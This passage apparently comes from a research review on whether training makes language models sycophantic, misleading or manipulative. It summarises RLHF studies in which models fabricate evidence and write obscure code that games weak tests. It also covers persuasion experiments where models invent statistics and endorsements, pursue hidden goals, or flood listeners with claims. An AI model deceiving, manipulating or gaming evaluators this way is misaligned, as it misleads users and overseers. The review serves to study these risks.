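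Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred. But raters also favored truthful replies, all else equal, so a reply that corrected a mistaken user gained favor for being truthful and lost some for disagreeing with the user.

This gave researchers a simple explanation for sycophancy, but later work has narrowed it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the same data and two other datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. Its grader accounts for whether the user's claim is valid, so it can distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets.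 The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The preference for agreement also depended on the subject, the user's openness, and the annotation process.

Training on human preferences therefore doesn't teach models to flatter in all cases, which fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favor flattery unevenly. A test that averages over subjects might miss the flattery that remains.

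### Wrong answers that look right

Preference data show which replies people choose, but not whether training on those choices makes errors harder to spot. In their own experiments with people, Sharma and colleagues explicitly instructed the model to deceive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models also become misleading without being told to. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training against a reward model built from human ratings.

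The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model receives a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), picks one of two answers and argues for it. In the programming task, the model writes a program to solve a problem. The program counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests, of which there are 34 on average.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for code, so they imitated how people check it. In a pilot, evaluators tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

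People then judged the model's answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. The 35 reading evaluators were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

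| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The bottom row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The share of correct answers barely improved, so most of the additional approval came from answers that only looked right. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Some of these errors may reflect uncertainty, because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as disagreeing with the model, even when the model was right.

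Error rates rose for 71 to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators had not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs written by the trained model than on those written by the original.

Both the original reading model and the trained one made up evidence, though the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. Training made the invented evidence more convincing. The trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. It also argued more consistently than the original, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

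The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore had to rely on their own three to five tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the original model's error.

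To test whether the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. For the reading task, though, this reward did not depend on the model's argument, and the resulting arguments were generally unconvincing. Part of the difference may therefore arise because only the flawed reward trained the model to argue.

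Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than chance on the programs from this experiment. A detector that works on deception researchers trained into a model deliberately may therefore fail on misleading answers that arise from ordinary-looking rewards.

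### Could the trained model have been honest?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and concluded that much of the effect might come from flaws in the training setup. They argue that the experiment shows little about how often standard training leads to misleading answers. They don't doubt the general danger, and Carroll had worked on the experiments with gameable users.

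The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could judge only whether the argument sounded right. The model in training did receive the passage, but the code cut it off after about 480 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it found that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to determine the answer. Without that information, a model can rarely learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to write convincing arguments. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

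Wen and colleagues told the critics that these limits were part of the design and reflected realistic human evaluation. That is a reasonable defense of the reward model, because a rater with three minutes cannot read 5,000 tokens carefully either. It is weaker for the shortened passages, since a company would normally let a model read the full text it is asked about.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and its reward model the full passage. They also switched to a newer Llama model, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49 to 72%. When they had repeated the original training, the reward had risen while correctness fell. This no longer happened when they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The original result therefore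 seems to depend on the model or instructions as well as on the missing text.

Their result undermines the claim that this kind of training improves only appearances. But they repeated only one of the three settings and did not recruit human evaluators, so they did not measure whether people would catch fewer of the remaining errors. A model that is right 72% of the time could still defend its remaining wrong answers more convincingly than before.

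They did not retrain the programming model but found similar problems in its setup. The setup cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code for reasons unrelated to evaluators.

Together, the two studies suggest that whether a model deceives depends on whether it can succeed honestly. Much like the prosecutor with a short list of evidence, the reading model had little true material to use, and the reward model could not see the passage that would have exposed its inventions. Once both models could read the passage, giving correct answers became an effective way to earn reward. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between feedback from paid annotators, which this experiment imitates, and feedback from a product's users. They say that training on user feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead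 people.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The evaluators in these experiments were trying to catch errors, but people in ordinary conversation may not be on their guard. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how far talking with a language model moves people's political opinions. Across three studies, they tested 19 models on 707 issues with 42,357 people in the UK. Some people joined more than one study, so the participant counts add up to 76,977.

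Participants rated a policy, such as the UK reaching net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if living costs rise, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to ten messages with a model that argued for the policy, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as cats or office work. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. In the first study, GPT-4o moved opinions by about nine points, and 36 to 42% of its effect remained a month later.

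The first study also supplied 56,283 conversations for training a reward model. This model, a copy of GPT-4o, learned to predict from part of a conversation how persuasive the whole would be. It also learned to predict other reactions, including the listener's next message and whether they gave a thumbs-up, which helped prevent it from memorizing its training data. In the second study, the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies to each message, and the listener saw the one that the reward model rated most persuasive. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 12, and the third study used N = 20.

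Hackenburg and colleagues compared this with training by imitation. They selected about 9,000 conversations that had shifted listeners' opinions more than expected, given the issue and the listener's starting opinion and background. They trained open models to write like the persuaders in those conversations.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The 81% of claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their average scores correlated strongly with the automatic ones (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation). All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain how well the automatic scores work for other models.

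### More persuasion, usually with less accuracy

The table gives the effects of several changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation of successful conversations, open models | +0.26* | +4.89 |
| Reward model added to closed models, third study | +0.80 | −0.30* |
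| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Ten times more computation in initial training, same chat training | +1.83 | +5.02 |

The reward model increased the open models' persuasive effect by about a third, from a baseline of 7.3 points. It made a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an actor without access to the largest models could use the method. Accuracy fell modestly, by 2.22 points, which amounts to one more inaccurate claim in every four or five conversations of ten claims each.

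Imitation had nearly the opposite result, even though its examples also came from conversations that had changed people's minds. Learning from successful persuasion therefore did not by itself make models less truthful. One possible reason for the gain in accuracy is that Hackenburg and colleagues had excluded conversations with the least persuasive models, most of which were small. Among models with the same chat training, larger ones made more accurate claims, so the smaller models may have become more accurate by imitating them.

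The reward model also had a much smaller effect on closed models such as GPT-4.5. It increased persuasion by an average of 0.63 points across both studies, with no clear loss of accuracy in either. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from.

The largest loss of accuracy was between the two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers did not train themselves. The versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their later training, but outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. The comparison shows that commercial training can make a model more persuasive and less accurate, but not that a reward for persuasion was responsible. The March version is not the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

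According to the paper's abstract, the training and prompting methods that increased persuasion also systematically decreased accuracy. This overstates the reward model's effect on closed models. Among models with the same chat training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, though the abstract's claim does not cover size. Greater persuasiveness is therefore compatible with higher accuracy, but the methods that increased persuasion most tended to reduce accuracy.

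Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the best model, instructions, training and personalization. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations in their data that it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The persuader made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%. A typical conversation therefore contained nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate ones instead of five.

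### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each persuader one of eight instructions. The most successful instruction, to lead with evidence, data and research findings, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing the model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than the simple instruction.

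The instruction to use evidence also lowered accuracy. Under this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the others, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. If we round to 25 and 10 claims, each conversation contained about 16 accurate and 9 or 10 inaccurate claims, up from about 8 and 2.

Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their experimental conditions, and 75% among models with commercial training. They conclude that current models persuade largely by providing a lot of information.

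However, the extra claims probably explain only a small part of the reward model's effect. The model raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it gained. It must also have selected for something else, perhaps claims that were more relevant to the listener or arguments that were easier to follow.

Personalization had a smaller effect than many people had feared. Some persuaders received the listener's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also details such as age, education and party. This added an average of 0.43 points, and no more than one point with any method tested.

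This small average effect does not necessarily conflict with the experiments of Williams and colleagues, in which chatbots learned to single out vulnerable users, because a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. Personalization could add about 0.43 points on average by moving everyone that much further, or by moving 2% of listeners more than 20 points further and nobody else. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as supporting theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways, but they did not test whether a model could exploit a small group with a particular weakness.

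### Byproduct or cause

The fall in accuracy has two possible explanations. Inaccurate claims may persuade people better than accurate ones, in which case a reward for persuasion directly favors them. Or persuasive replies may contain more claims and therefore more errors, which would make inaccuracy a byproduct that spreads by what Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. If false claims are a byproduct, developers could penalize them and reduce persuasiveness only slightly, but if false claims are a cause of persuasion, the penalty would work against the main reward.

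Hackenburg and colleagues lean toward the byproduct explanation, mainly because of an experiment with the largest Llama model. One group of participants talked with a version that was given the usual instruction to use evidence, and another group talked with a version that was told to play an unscrupulous canvasser and make up evidence. The second version's share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 points higher, but it was no more persuasive. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower (95% confidence interval −1.74 to +0.28).

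This result is evidence against a large advantage from telling a model to lie. But it is a weak test of whether lies persuade, because the instruction hardly changed how much the model lied. With ten claims per conversation, an increase of 2.51 percentage points means about one more inaccurate claim in every four conversations. Even if each of those claims were quite persuasive, the average effect would be small.

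A model instructed to lie may also lie less skillfully than one that learned to in training. Wen and colleagues' reading model fabricated evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the later fabrications more convincing. Instructed lies can therefore fail to persuade people even if optimization would have produced lies that work.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared persuasion across all their experimental conditions, using the average number of claims and of inaccurate claims in each. In the third study, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion. The gain was 0.30 points smaller for an inaccurate claim, so it was close to zero. In the second study, the gain was 0.49 points for an accurate claim and 0.35 points smaller for an inaccurate one, though this difference could have been due to chance. Inaccurate claims were not significantly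 more persuasive than accurate ones in any of the studies. This analysis compares whole conditions rather than individual claims, so something else could explain the pattern. For example, a weak model may both make more mistakes and argue badly.

The imitation results also suggest that inaccurate claims were not an important source of persuasion. Imitation raised accuracy by nearly five points without making the models less persuasive.

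The byproduct explanation is therefore more likely for these models and topics, though not established. More claims also plausibly mean more errors. A model can probably give a few well-known facts about most policies, but to produce 25 it may have to use figures it learned poorly or make some up. A cleaner test would keep the number of claims constant and vary only whether they are true.

### Whether inaccuracy counts as manipulation

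A low accuracy score doesn't show how the errors arose. A persuader might cite an outdated figure, exaggerate a real finding or invent a study. All three can mislead a listener, but citing an outdated figure may be an ordinary mistake.

Deception, as defined earlier, requires that the false belief serve the speaker's goal or raise its score. If inaccurate claims are only a byproduct, whether they meet this condition depends on what the model would otherwise have written. A false claim that persuades exactly as well as a true one helps the model only if it has run out of true claims and would otherwise have had to stop. The statistical comparison does not settle whether this happened, since an inaccurate claim added about 0.14 points in the second study and almost nothing in the third.

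The answer is clearer under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, because it depends on the likely effect on the listener. An invented statistic that changes someone's mind about a policy is manipulative, whether or not training favored the invention. The definition excludes inaccurate details that don't affect the person's decision.

Making a large number of claims could be manipulative even if every one of them is true, because nobody can check 22 claims during a nine-minute chat. The persuader is exploiting a mental shortcut if listeners take the amount of evidence as a sign that the position must be right, but is using ordinary, though one-sided, rational persuasion if they weigh the claims and learn from them. Using the reward model with the open models made listeners feel that they had learned more, but people can feel informed by claims they haven't evaluated, so this doesn't show which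 of the two happened.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed every persuader not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants knew from the consent form that they might talk with an AI, but they learned the purpose of the conversation only afterward. On definitions that require a hidden aim, this would count as manipulation even in conversations with no false claims. The concealment is not evidence that optimization makes models more manipulative, however, because the researchers required it both with and without the reward model.

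## Are deceptive arguments more persuasive than honest ones?

A reward for persuasion makes deception more common only if deceptive arguments score better than the honest ones a model would otherwise give, or are easier for the model to find. Several research groups have tested this by exposing people to both kinds of argument. In most of these experiments, the researchers don't train a model but instruct it how to argue, then measure how much people change their minds.

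Researchers have tested three different tactics under similar names: inventing or distorting evidence, putting pressure on people's emotions, and hiding an aim. A chatbot can hide its aim and still tell the truth, and it can frighten someone with accurate facts. Evidence about how persuasive one tactic is therefore doesn't settle how persuasive the others are.

### Invented evidence

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the earliest comparisons, *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024). Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on social and political issues. Readers were persuaded most by the arguments written under instructions that allowed the model to invent facts. Yeo, Jin and colleagues report in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (2026) that the models made up authorities, manipulated statistics and appealed to emotions.

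The models in that study are now several generations old, and readers saw one short text and could not ask questions about it. The instructions may also have changed how detailed the arguments were, not just whether they were true. A model free to invent sources will probably cite more of them and give more precise numbers, which may be why the deceptive texts were more persuasive. To separate the effect of detail from that of deception, researchers would have to compare invented statistics with real ones that are equally specific.

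Yeo and colleagues came closer to such a test by including arguments that used only facts. They asked 602 people about ten topics, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat. For each topic, participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, read an argument written by Claude Sonnet 4, and rated their agreement again. Each participant saw only one kind of argument: one of eight deceptive strategies, a mixture of three of them, or facts alone. The arguments supported the participant's existing view on five topics and opposed it on the other five.

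Four of the strategies succeeded significantly more often when they opposed the reader's view. The table shows how often readers moved in the intended direction.

| Strategy | Example | Argument supports the reader's view | Argument opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Inventing or cherry-picking statistics | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Dismissing objections as speculation | 28.2% | 57.3% |
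| Authority misuse | Making up an endorsement by a Nobel laureate | 27.0% | 39.7% |
| Topic manipulation | Attacking the motives of opponents | 27.3% | 39.0% |

These percentages don't show whether deception beats honesty, because honest arguments may also work better on people who disagree. The comparison with the facts-only group is more informative. Among readers who disagreed, only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation changed opinions significantly more than facts alone. Yeo and colleagues report no such advantage for the other six strategies, including emotional manipulation and appeals to what most people think.

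Information manipulation is the strategy most like the fabrications that Wei and colleagues' prosecutors learned, so its success supports the worry about training. Uncertainty exploitation shifts the burden of proof, for example by asking whether the world can really wait for perfect electric cars. It can do this without any false statement.

Ten of the participants in a smaller follow-up read arguments while thinking aloud, and some of them were persuaded by evidence they doubted. One called a statistic "too absurdly high" but still thought the situation it described was possible. Another, who strongly opposed a ban on gasoline cars, read that switching to electric vehicles would cut toxic emissions by over 90%. This participant didn't know whether the number was real but moved to neutral on the ban.

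The advantage over facts might be smaller on topics where fewer people are undecided, since Yeo and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which many were. They also tested each strategy with just 20 texts, one for each side of each topic, so an unusually dull set of factual texts could account for some of the difference.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*, Danry and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot explain why news headlines were supposedly true or false. According to Yeo and colleagues, deceptive explanations led people to believe misinformation more strongly than they did without any AI, and were more persuasive than truthful explanations.

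But the number of changed beliefs can be a misleading measure of persuasiveness. Suppose 70 of 100 people already judge a headline correctly, and any explanation convinces half of those who disagree with it. The deceptive explanation then changes the minds of 35 of the 70 people who disagree with it, and the honest one 15 of the 30, even though both are equally convincing. A fair comparison has to account for how many people disagreed with each explanation at the start.

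A model in training rarely chooses which side to argue. A model that sells shoes, for example, has to argue for the shoes. The important comparison for training is therefore between false and true evidence for the same assigned position, which is the comparison Yeo and colleagues made. It is a separate question whether people are easier to convince of truths than of falsehoods, but the answer affects how much the reward penalizes a model for being wrong.

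### Arguing for the wrong answer

Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people and a language model try to steer quiz-takers toward right and wrong answers. The model was more persuasive than the people, even though they had an incentive to succeed. This result compares the model with people rather than deceptive arguments with honest ones. A model can beat people at arguing for wrong answers and still be more persuasive when arguing for right ones.

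Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a model argue people into and out of conspiracy theories. One of their main findings is the paper's title, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. In earlier experiments, chatbots had talked many people out of such beliefs, so they can evidently persuade people in both directions.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied repeated conversations with the same chatbot. In their main design, participants answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded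 people in the fifth.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues treat these as equal, so participants apparently could not tell from the conversations alone which chatbot had been misleading them.

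A good record could also make a later falsehood more convincing. In the first experiment, in which participants received feedback, the chatbot with a perfect record shifted people's confidence toward its final answer by an estimated 45 points, and by 46 points when that answer was false. The 46-point estimate is rough because only 24 people in this group heard a false claim, but it gives no sign that true answers were more persuasive.

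Across the four experiments, true positions had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. The researchers had chosen the questions for their difficulty. In a preliminary test with two options per question, students got 47% right, slightly less than they would by guessing. Most participants therefore had little knowledge to help them resist a fluent argument for the wrong answer. True positions would presumably have a larger advantage on questions people know more about.

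Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. This is a correlation, and persuaders may flatter people who are already receptive. But if flattery does help, training for persuasion could also make models more flattering.

### Fear, guilt and other kinds of pressure

The largest test of manipulative pressure is the DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read information cards that favored one option, and the rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly promoted one. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the goal of promoting that option and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

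DeepMind counted the tactics only in the policy conversations. Under the explicit instructions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% under the ordinary ones. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other, despite the gap in manipulative replies.

Akbulut and colleagues report that the explicit instructions had a significant advantage over the ordinary ones on only two of twelve outcomes. They more often strengthened participants' existing preferences in the investment task, and more often reversed their preference between supplements. The other outcomes included signing a petition and giving up part of a bonus. The two advantages are hard to interpret because nobody counted the manipulative cues in those conversations.

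People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it maligned other people or raised doubts about the person's surroundings, for example by suggesting that information sources are unreliable. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did afterward. A model may appeal to guilt when a listener is already resisting, so these correlations don't prove that appeals to guilt make a model less persuasive. If they do, a reward for persuasion would make such appeals less common, as the theory predicts for any tactic that lowers the score.

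The eight tactics in this study include false promises but not invented evidence, so its results are compatible with those of Yeo and colleagues, who also found no advantage for emotional manipulation over facts. Together, the studies suggest that training for persuasion is more likely to favor fabricated evidence than appeals to fear or guilt, at least in short exchanges with strangers.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, looked for a similar connection in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o about topics such as loneliness, investing and work. In some conversations, the model had a hidden goal, such as making the user more dependent on AI. The researchers then applied scoring methods from earlier research on manipulation and measured how well the scores predicted how much each person's belief changed.

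Almost none of the scores correlated with the size of the change. The correlation was 0.004 for a truthfulness score and −0.02 for a detector of mental manipulation. Only a general rating of how persuasive the model was had a higher correlation, a modest 0.14. But GPT-4o produced all the scores, and inaccurate scoring could hide a real relationship. The measure also counted changes in either direction, including changes against the model's hidden goal. The study gives reason to doubt that detected tactics are a good guide to influence, but it can't establish that the tactics have no effect.

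These results differ from those of the Old Bailey games, where misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication all correlated with success. The juror in those games was a language model instructed to treat the prosecutor's evidence as true.

### Facts, and how many of them

If manipulative pressure often adds little, honest evidence may account for most of the persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts* with 2,193 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described their belief and the reasons for it, and a chatbot argued against it. The researchers removed possible causes of the chatbot's success one at a time.

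Most of these changes made little difference. The chatbot still reduced belief when the researchers:

- told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds;
- presented the exchange as a debate;
- told it to inform people and not to persuade them;
- roughly halved the length of its replies;
- replaced the conversation with a single tailored message.

Telling the chatbot to persuade without evidence or rational argument was the only change that substantially weakened the effect. Chatbots told not to use facts were also far less persuasive in experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

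These experiments compare evidence with no evidence, so they don't show that true evidence beats false evidence. In the election studies, most of the claims the researchers checked were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made inaccurate claims more often. In the conspiracy experiment, the chatbot also had the easier side to argue, because many popular conspiracy theories conflict with a large body of evidence.

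*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that quantity matters. Its four experiments, with 6,923 listeners, compared language models with ordinary people, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The models moved opinions on British policy issues 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

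The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. To remove this advantage, the researchers made some of the models write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, without changing how honest they were supposed to be. These models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and they no longer did better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

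Listeners also enjoyed conversations with slow, short replies less and felt less understood. But their ratings fell most for argument strength and how much they had learned, which suggests that the information mattered more than the friendliness. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

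Listeners were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims had seemed less useful than accurate ones, and telling a model to make up evidence had not made it more persuasive. The newer experiments used only leading models, which reduced the risk of confusing the effect of false claims with the general weakness of small models.

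Neither study suggests that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. But false claims only need to be equally persuasive to create a problem for training, because a model that has used every true claim it knows can still invent more. Cutting the claims from 37 to 12 reduced the models' persuasion by 4.2 points. If the number of claims explains this whole loss, and each doubling of claims adds the same amount, then each doubling adds about 2.6 points. By this rough estimate, a model that knows 15 true claims about a policy could gain 2.6 points by inventing 15 more.

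This is an upper estimate, since speed and length probably mattered for other reasons too. It also assumes that invented claims are as convincing as real ones and that nobody checks them. But a persuasion reward could still favor fabrication in this way, even if people don't find lies especially persuasive.

Giving people many honest facts can also persuade them outside politics. In the last of the four experiments, a Claude model and professional canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with an unrelated conversation, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. A model rewarded for donations could therefore raise them effectively by honest means, at least for a charity with real achievements to describe.

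### Hidden aims

A chatbot can also try to persuade covertly, by slipping arguments into conversations about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use over eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was designed to do so. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

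Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. This is evidence against the fear that a chatbot can easily change its users' politics without their noticing.

This result doesn't show that concealment makes an argument weaker. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, and many people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The open conversation ensured that people heard the arguments and paid attention to them. It also came at the end of the study, so its effect may have had less time to fade. A fair test of concealment would give both groups the same arguments and tell only one group what the chatbot was trying to do.

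Experiments that warn people about AI persuasion have had mixed results. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, telling people that the chatbot would try to change their minds did not make it noticeably less persuasive. But the full title of *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) states that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. This study covered 60 British policy positions, and one of its disclosures showed people the chatbot's instructions, which is probably a stronger warning than a general notice that the chatbot will disagree. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a brief lesson can make people harder to persuade.

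The subject may also matter. Someone who reads that a chatbot has instructions to promote one side of a policy debate has good reason to suspect it is leaving out the other side, but a person who believes in a conspiracy theory may find the counterevidence just as relevant whatever the chatbot's motives. If disclosure does weaken political persuasion, training a model to shift beliefs would reward it for hiding its aim whenever it could.

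An experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) suggests that a chatbot's hidden goal can be harmful even without special tactics. According to a summary by Shen and colleagues, people who talked with a covertly manipulative chatbot shifted toward harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots with only a hidden incentive were nearly as effective at this as those that also used explicit psychological strategies. A developer who looked only for known tactics could therefore miss much of the influence.

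### When deception pays

Several of these results come from very different situations, which may be why they look contradictory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of seven studies that compared how persuasive AI and humans are. The results varied widely, mostly depending on the model, the topic, and whether the AI wrote a single message or held a conversation. The same factors probably affect how persuasive deceptive arguments are compared with honest ones.

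In the study by Yeo and colleagues, the more readers knew about a topic, the less they were persuaded by deceptive arguments against their view. For each additional standard deviation of knowledge, their views shifted 0.36 points less on the seven-point scale under information manipulation and 0.67 points less under uncertainty exploitation. Readers who did better on a short test of careful reasoning were also harder to persuade, while general trust in AI made no significant difference. Rewarding a model for persuading mostly well-informed people should therefore favor fabrication less than rewarding it for persuading the general public.

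People resist false claims better when they can check them than when they are only suspicious. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback more than halved the success of the always-wrong chatbot, but only after people had learned that its earlier advice was wrong. In most of the other experiments, participants gave their final rating within minutes and without outside help. A company that measures persuasion at the end of a conversation similarly rewards false claims before customers have had a chance to discover that they are false. If the company waited until customers had used the product, a false claim about it would be more likely to lower the score.

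The size of any advantage for deception also depends on what it is compared with. Yeo and colleagues compared deceptive texts with texts containing only facts. DeepMind compared a model instructed to manipulate with one that was already trying to persuade people and sometimes used the same tactics on its own. Manipulation can look powerful next to a short text or an evasive answer, but it adds less when the honest alternative is a capable model with plenty of evidence. The format may matter too, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. In a live conversation, a listener can question a dubious claim, but the model can also defend it.

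Jones and colleagues found that people began with high trust in chatbots and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Over repeated conversations, a deceptive chatbot would thus lose the trust of users who can check its claims, but it might keep misleading those who can't. The effect of a single conversation also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. A reward based on the immediate change in belief would count the full 12.9 points. If invented evidence loses its effect faster than real evidence because people later hear it contradicted, basing the reward on a delayed measurement would reduce the incentive to fabricate.

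## What deployed chatbots show

A chatbot's behavior is harder to trace to its training in deployment than in an experiment, where researchers know exactly what they reward. Companies combine many rewards, change several things at once and publish few details. The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

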